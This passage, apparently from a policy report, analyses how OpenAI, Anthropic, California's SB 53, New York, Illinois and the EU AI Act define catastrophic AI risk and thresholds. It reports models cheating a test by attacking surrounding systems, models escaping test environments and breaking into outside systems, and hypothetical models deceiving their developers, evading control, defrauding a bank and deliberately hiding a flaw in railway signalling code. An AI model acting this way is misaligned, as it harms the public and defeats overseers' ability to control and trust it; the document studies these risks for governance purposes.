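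The experts in these trials could step in for safety but could not give Astra ideas. According to OpenAI, the browser that Astra broke into after 29 hours turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version.

This doesn't quite match the definition of Critical. One route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described trials on one browser and one operating system. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra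 was still below Critical, so its classification looks like a cautious reading of mixed evidence.

OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions by Astra itself were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for harmful actions by the models themselves, OpenAI ran a simulation in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The case for releasing Astra therefore depended partly on how it tends to behave, although the threshold concerns only what it can do.

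Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not give a date for the wider release. That release began two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws but would not write attacks. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also added a monitor that can stop Astra mid-task, and warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

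OpenAI's conduct fits its framework only loosely. It had promised to halt work on any Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient under the framework, though the latest known version contains no standard for Critical safeguards.

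### Anthropic's findings and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. Its recent models appear to have crossed CB-1. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed".

Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2 because it could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this finding depends heavily on studies that people have to run. Such studies can reflect the real threat more closely than automated tests, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

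Anthropic responded to the risk by releasing the model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had expected to recognise the moment a model crossed a threshold, and to use that as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models clearly approached some thresholds and then stayed in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

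Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported the trial by Hong and colleagues in the hope of a clearer answer, but considered that result ambiguous too. The company also noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

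### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Because of this uncertainty, both companies apply the safeguards as a precaution once they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that called for them, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI followed the same rule in its August announcement about Astra.

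The argument for the rule is that leaving out a needed safeguard could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary one. Missing safeguards could contribute to thousands of deaths, while unnecessary ones waste money and annoy users. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 protections as reasonable. Waiting for proof would also take too long. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, but its results didn't come out until February 2026.

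The objection is that this rule leaves too much to the developer's discretion. A written threshold describes what a model can do, but the safeguards depend on how unsure the developer is, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much doubt is enough to require them. Two companies with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions. A company also has less reason to admit doubt when the safeguards are expensive.

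The developer can also change a threshold's wording. Before Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, the threshold covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one. But a model that greatly sped up such a team without replacing its world-class specialist might have met the old wording and not the new one.

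This objection is largely correct, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof. Someone would still have to decide what counts as proof, and their mistakes would more often leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Companies also don't always use their discretion in their own favour. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though it had commercial reasons, and some evidence, for keeping it below that level.

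Companies could reduce their discretion by stating in advance which results would rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and by letting outsiders check the decision. OpenAI partly does the first with its indicative scores, but its committee can choose whether to ask for independent opinions. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, though the company said in February that its models did not yet require one.

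Another weakness of the rule is that it can stop a threshold from distinguishing between models. Once every new model passes the easy tests, they all get the same label, however much more dangerous each is than the last. OpenAI is already considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because models may have reached the highest level the tests can measure. Anthropic has also found that the label does little to persuade other companies or governments to act, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument.

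## Which harms do American laws count, and by which routes?

American developers' thresholds were voluntary until California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

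California's law defines a type of harm and leaves each company to work out which abilities could lead to it and where to set the thresholds. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own framework, but the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore mainly determines which dangers a developer has to look for and report. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition.

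### California's definition, part by part

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to a large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage or take property worth more than $1 billion. It must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

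- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause)
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the autonomy clause)
- evades the control of its developer or user (the control clause)

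Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet both the test of size and one of the tests of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* wrongly lists them as alternatives. A model that might escape its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk unless its escape could foreseeably lead to harm on the required scale.

The law doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Presumably a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is more than trivial. The law doesn't attach a probability to either word, so two developers could agree that a disaster had a one-in-100,000 chance and still disagree about whether the law covered it.

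"Materially contributing" to a harm requires less than causing it. Suppose a terrorist group needs money, a laboratory and a model's advice to release a pathogen. None of these is enough alone, but each could contribute materially. The text does not require that the attack would have failed without the model (the "but-for" test) or that the model was the main cause. The word "materially" probably excludes trivial help, such as translating a shopping list, but the law does not define it either.

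The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators before a floor vote, quotes a letter from trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce. The groups asked for a statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exemption. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to make a weapon, the original developer's release may still count as a material contribution.

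The single-incident rule can exclude very large harms made up of many small ones. An agent that extorted $10,000 from each of 200,000 people would take $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200,000 incidents, each far below the damage threshold. Meta's framework, by contrast, has a threshold for mass-scale fraud.

Legislators chose the three kinds of conduct because each would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. They were following the advice of experts whom Newsom had asked to study the subject. The group had recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines, which is close to OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The focus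 on marginal risk explains the weapons clause well but the inclusion of theft less well, since swindlers have never needed much expertise.

The weapons clause applies when a person uses the model's help, but the autonomy clause excludes harm if a person meaningfully directs the model. So if a hacker used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and supervised each step, SB 53 would probably not count the risk, however many people died. OpenAI and Google both have cyber thresholds that can cover such a case.

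### Public information, share prices and other software

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model that recites a textbook chapter on toxins therefore adds no catastrophic risk under the definition. Other foundation models don't count as sources, so a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's gives the same information.

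This exemption works somewhat like the pre-AI baselines that OpenAI and Google use, but it is less stable. If someone posts a model's detailed instructions on a website, that website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the next model to give the same instructions might be exempt.

The exclusion is harder to apply when every fact is public but the guidance isn't. The Assembly committee contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can put the information together and guide that person through making a pathogen. The committee apparently distinguished tailored guidance from public information. That is sensible, since troubleshooting is often the hard part for a novice.

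Another exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. For example, a hospital's computer system might use a model to write appointment reminders, while a separate program miscalculates drug doses and patients die. The model was part of the system but had nothing to do with the deaths. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to add little beyond reassurance for developers.

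The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it does not treat a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. The rule on shares matters particularly for deception, because if a model spread a false story that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

SB 53 originally defined "dangerous capability" separately. In a July 2025 draft, the term meant a model's "capacity" to do any of four things, and a catastrophic risk was one that involved such a capability, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). In September, legislators moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk and changed much of the wording.

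SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The table shows the June 2024 version of that bill, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Legislators amended it again before the veto.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
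| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Adding events together | Yes, for related cyberattacks | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" | No |
| Weapons | Creation or use that causes mass casualties | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |
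| Cyberattacks | Any on critical infrastructure | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Serious or violent felonies by an autonomous model | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | No separate entry | Included | Included |
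| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |

Halving the number of casualties required broadened the definition, but almost every other change between July and September narrowed it. The Assembly committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The most important change was probably deleting "assist" from the cyber entry, which excluded the ordinary case of a criminal who uses a model as a tool.

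The change from what a model can do to what it is "doing" had less effect. A developer must still set thresholds for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, but the statute no longer lists those capabilities separately, and it requires a framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds. It is unclear whether a framework with no threshold for autonomous fraud, for example, would comply.

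SB 1047 had a broader definition and much stronger duties. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In the terms used earlier, he thought the bill gave too little weight to affordances. SB 53 has the same limitation, because it also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them.

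### Where deception enters

Deception appears in SB 53 in three places, though only one of them uses the word.

SB 53's autonomy clause includes "theft by false pretense", which means lying to people so that they willingly hand over property. This harm is indirect, but the law applies the same standard of severity to it as to harm from a biological weapon.

Deaths caused by deception are harder to classify. A human who deliberately tricked a nurse into giving a fatal dose could be guilty of murder, because criminal law generally treats someone who uses an unwitting helper as having done the act himself. The autonomy clause could therefore cover a model that misled the operators of a chemical plant into releasing a toxic gas. But murder also requires a particular state of mind. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 dealt with this by classifying the model's conduct as the crime it would be if a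 human had done the same thing "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such wording, so a court might have to decide what the model intended.

The control clause gives loss of control the same legal status as weapons. OpenAI's framework has no firm threshold for loss of control. The clause does not mention deception, but a model could evade control by lying to its overseers as well as by breaking out of a computer system.

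The explicit reference is in the list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. One kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that company's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other kinds of incident all require actual harm:

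- death or bodily injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about

Deception is therefore the only near miss that a developer has to report. This exception is useful because a warning that comes after a deceptive model has killed someone is too late to prevent the death.

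This exception is narrow, though, because it covers lies to the developer but not to customers or the public. The condition about increased catastrophic risk, which was not in the July draft, leaves the developer to judge how serious the episode was. The exemption for tests applies only to tests meant to bring out this behaviour, so a developer might still have to report a model that deceived it during an ordinary coding or hacking test. The reports are confidential, so the public will learn little about any single case, but from January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary without names.

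### New York's rule on intervening actors

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different definition. It covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and other legal commentary. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, either through a weapon or through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

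The act also had a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening" human, someone whose own choice comes between the developer's work and the harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of them, and it had to be harm that could not have been "reasonably prevented". The explainer probably reverses the last condition, which as written would make developers answer for harms they could not prevent and excuse them for harms they could.

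If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, the "substantial factor" condition is similar to California's "materially contribute", though perhaps somewhat stricter. A "probable consequence" is much harder to show. Millions of people use a leading model and almost none of them want to make a pathogen, so a developer could argue that an attack was foreseeable but not probable. Developers could make that argument about nearly every catastrophic misuse, because catastrophes are rare. Read literally, the rule could have excluded many of the cases the act was written for.

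Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk reported. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same exclusions. It also drops the original act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

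A large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm. But this is no longer part of the definition, so a developer can't leave a danger out of its risk assessment merely because it depends on a criminal's choice. The argument may also be of little use in court under this act, because who caused the harm doesn't matter in most of the disputes it covers. New York's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish documents, making false statements, not reporting incidents or breaking its own framework.

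New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition, its exclusions and its reportable deception incident almost word for word. Like New York's law, it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

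The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the company chose the right thresholds. An auditor could therefore catch a company that ignored its own cyber threshold but might miss one that set the threshold too high.

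Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. This also means any gap in California's definition is now a gap in all three laws.

No comparable federal statute existed when Illinois acted. At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Shortly before New York enacted its law, President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot normally override a state statute by itself, but Congress can, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California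 and New York also allow their agencies to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict.

### Four cases under SB 53

No court or agency is known to have applied the definition to facts like those below, so the answers are interpretations of the statute's wording, not settled law. Each case assumes that the model is large enough for SB 53 to apply and that the harm is large enough to count.

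If a novice made a pathogen with a model's help and released it in a city, killing 200 people, SB 53 would very probably cover the deaths. The weapons clause does not require the model to act alone, so the novice's free choice to kill does not matter. The developer's best argument would be that the model gave only help that anyone could find in a library. The clause requires the assistance to be "expert-level", but the person receiving it can be a beginner, so a model's help could qualify if it diagnosed the novice's failed experiments as a specialist would. The help from the models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might not have qualified, because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences.

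Suppose next that an agent, with no one directing it, poses as a bank's executives and persuades the staff to transfer $1.5 billion. This is theft by false pretense, and SB 53 probably covers it if the money leaves in one transfer. The staff were the targets of the deception and were not meaningfully supervising the agent, though a developer could argue that their approval was human intervention.

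The reading is less certain if the agent takes the money in 500 transfers of $3 million over six months. Under the July draft, this would have been one "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words, so a developer has a good argument that the transfers were 500 separate incidents. The result also changes if a criminal gang closely supervises the agent, because the autonomy clause would no longer apply, even though the bank would lose the same amount and the deceived staff would not know whether the agent was supervised.

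In the third case, a political group uses a model to write thousands of false stories about a religious minority, and 80 people die in the riots that follow. SB 53 almost certainly does not cover this, however much the stories contributed to the deaths, because the model did nothing on the statute's list. It did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and the group directed its work. If an agent had run the campaign alone, the law would probably still not apply, because most propaganda falls well short of murder or assault.

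In its September analysis, the Assembly committee discussed persuasive chatbots and faked recordings at some length, and warned that such manipulation on a large scale "could undermine democratic institutions". It did not explain why the definition leaves out this kind of manipulation. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a clause on comparable grave harms, which might have covered the riots.

The last case is sabotage. A railway asks a model to write part of its signalling software, and the model deliberately hides a flaw in it. The railway's engineers review the code and install it. A year later the signals fail, two trains collide, and 60 people die.

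SB 53 probably covers this case, but less clearly than it covers the pathogen or the single transfer. Planting the flaw might count as murder or as a cyberattack, a term the statute does not define. The developer would argue that the engineers' review was human oversight. The best answer is that a review the model set out to fool was not "meaningful" oversight. If a court disagreed, the control clause might still apply, because a model that secretly works against its user's instructions has arguably evaded the user's control, even without leaving its server.

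The year's delay should not matter, since the statute has no time limit. The definition of "incident" could matter. If the same flaw caused three crashes in different months, with 20 deaths in each, the total would pass 50 only if the incident was the planting of the flaw rather than each crash. The text refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which favours treating the planting as the incident.

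If the model had written the same flaw by mistake, SB 53 would not cover the deaths, because an error is not murder, a cyberattack or an evasion of control. The developer would therefore need to know whether the model acted deliberately, and a year later it may have no records that show this. Even if someone found the flaw before the crash, the developer might not have to report it, because the model deceived the railway, and the duty to report deception applies only when a model deceives its own developer.

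## How does European law classify models and treat manipulation?

European rules list harmful manipulation alongside biological weapons as a risk, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most manipulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, identifies the most advanced general-purpose models mainly by how much computing went into training them. It requires the provider of each such model, the company that puts it on the European market, to assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. The Act also bans certain manipulative uses of AI, regardless of the model's capability.

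### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act calls these large-scale risks *systemic*, and Article 3(65) sets three conditions for them. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely, for example from one model into thousands of products that other companies build on it.

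This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so damage to an election could count even if nobody died. Its standard also rises as the technology advances. Under a literal reading, a model that led the field in 2024 and has since fallen behind no longer has high-impact capabilities, though it can do as much damage as before. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

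Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if evaluations, such as benchmark tests, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, has such capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

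The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it and to explore thresholds based partly on capability.

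When the Commission considers designating a model, it must look at seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

| Criterion | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) | Size, a rough guide to capability |
| Quality or size of the training data | Training effort, a rough guide to capability |
| Computing used in training, or its cost, duration or energy use | Training effort, a rough guide to capability |
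| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Partly capability |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Capability, with some affordances |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

Only the fifth criterion measures capability directly, and none measures propensity. The two criteria on reach matter most for manipulation, because a moderately persuasive model with 100 million users may mislead more people than a highly persuasive one with few users. However, the Commission probably could not designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 allows it to rely on a model's "impact", but a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

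### The four risks in the Code of Practice

According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code or by other means.

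The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to look for systemic risks of any kind, and always to assess these four:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the Code, harmful manipulation is the risk that a model helps to bring about a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or how they act. The people targeted must be either a large population or "high-stakes decision-makers", and the methods are deception, persuasion and messages tailored to the individual. A model can pose this risk by greatly improving someone's ability to use these methods, particularly in long conversations and where people don't know, or can't reasonably detect, that they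 are being influenced. The definition lists damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as possible results.

The definition sets its threshold by the size or importance of the target rather than by a minimum death toll. A model that tricks one nurse into giving a wrong dose probably falls outside it, because she is not a large population and is unlikely to be a "high-stakes decision-maker". The Code doesn't define that term, though it would presumably include a finance minister.

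The definition is also unclear about honest persuasion. If a political party used a model to write every voter a truthful but personally tailored letter, it would be using persuasion and personalised targeting on a large population. Whether this counts depends on the word "distortion", and the Code provides no test for distinguishing it from ordinary campaigning.

Signatories must consider how a model tends to behave and the conditions it is used in, as well as what it can do. An appendix to the chapter lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other conditions that can be sources of systemic risk. For manipulation, the main capability is skill at persuading or deceiving people, and the main propensity is a tendency to use that skill harmfully. The relevant affordances include the number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

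The appendix also lists features that make a risk more serious, such as speed and irreversibility. These resemble OpenAI's criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, but the Code does not require them. A slow campaign that opponents could answer might therefore still count under the Code.

### Risk tiers and acceptance

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define *risk tiers*, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the signatory can add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. If tiers are unsuitable for some other systemic risk, a signatory can use a different kind of criterion, but it must use tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

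Signatories of the Code must find a way to measure manipulation even if the available tests are poor, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold for a capability only if someone can measure it. OpenAI has written a manipulation tier to meet the Code's rule, though persuasion is on neither list in its main framework. The rule makes it harder for companies to use the difficulty of testing a danger as a reason to ignore it, but a company may respond by choosing a tier that is easy to measure and has little to do with real influence campaigns.

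Suppose a company sets its next manipulation tier at the point where a model changes people's minds twice as often as a trained campaigner does, and its tests give a ratio of 1.7. The company can't conclude on that result alone that the model is below the tier, because the Code requires a safety margin. The margin is needed because the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the assessment, or users may get around its safeguards.

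If the risk is unacceptable once the company allows for this margin, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. The company can proceed only when it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. These requirements apply to developing a model and using it internally as well as releasing it.

The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. A signatory can revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, so CSET seems too optimistic when it argues that setting criteria in advance prevents companies from relaxing them just before a release. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of any revision within five business days of approving it, but the public may see only a summary.

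Signatories are still working out how to assess manipulation. A taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code, a decision it announced in July 2025. It must still comply with Article 55, but it doesn't have to adopt the Code's definition of harmful manipulation or set a tier for it. Its own framework covers mass fraud but has no threshold for political influence.

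### The separate ban on manipulative practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The techniques must also appreciably weaken someone's ability to make an informed decision, whether or not that was the aim. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

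The ban depends on what a system does to people, not on how capable its model is. A chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings could violate it even if its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Being extremely persuasive is not enough to violate it. The ban also sets no minimum number of victims, so it could cover a system that deceived a single nurse into harming a patient, which the Code's definition probably leaves out.

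The ban is also narrower than the Code because it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Physical, psychological and financial harm are the clearest examples. A campaign of lies that changed a million votes would count as harmful manipulation under the Code, but a regulator applying Article 5 would have to identify significant harm to a person or group. It is unclear whether living under a government elected by deception would qualify.

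Since 2 December 2026, the EU's list of banned practices has also covered AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These bans also depend on what a system produces, regardless of its general ability.

A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking an Article 5 ban, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office enforces the bans when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new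 transparency requirements* (2026).

### The influence campaign and the planted flaw

The Code covers the kind of risk posed by the political group whose AI-written false stories about a religious minority lead to deadly riots, though SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover that case. The Code applies because the stories use deception to distort the beliefs of a large population. It doesn't matter that people ran the campaign, whether the deaths came from one incident or several, or whether anyone died at all. A signatory should therefore have considered such a campaign before releasing the model.

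That doesn't make the provider responsible for the riots. The Code concerns how well the provider assessed and reduced the risk, and it might reasonably have found the risk acceptable. The provider could argue that writing false stories takes little skill and that older models or people could have written them just as well. This argument would be weaker if the model had chosen the most receptive readers and talked to each of them for weeks.

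Article 5 might also apply, because harm to the minority counts even though it was the rioters who were deceived. The political group would be a more obvious target than the model's developer. The group's best defence would be that the ban covers systems that use deceptive techniques, whereas here people did the deceiving and the software only wrote the text. That defence would be weaker if a chatbot had argued with readers directly.

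The model that hides a flaw in a railway's signalling software fits the Code less well, because sabotage is not one of the four risks. The closest is loss of control, which can arise from deception or from a model's "misalignment with human intent". The Code's definition is met if people cannot reliably direct a model or cannot shut it down. The railway could still have shut the model down, but was not reliably directing it. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the Code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

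A single crash may still be too local to count as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code is more likely to apply if the same model tends to plant flaws for many customers. SB 53 has no such requirement, so it is more likely to cover the single crash.

Unlike SB 53, the Code can also apply if the model wrote the flaw by mistake, because the Code lists unreliable performance among the propensities that can create systemic risk. A signatory would therefore have to consider a model that often made such mistakes.

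The crash would probably have to be reported in either version of the case, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes one that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. The engineers' approval of the code wouldn't remove that duty. If the railway found the flaw before any crash, the flaw would count as a near miss under the Code, which can require a signatory to reassess its framework.

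### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As far as is publicly known, it has used only the power to demand information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions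 about their Article 55 duties.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*).

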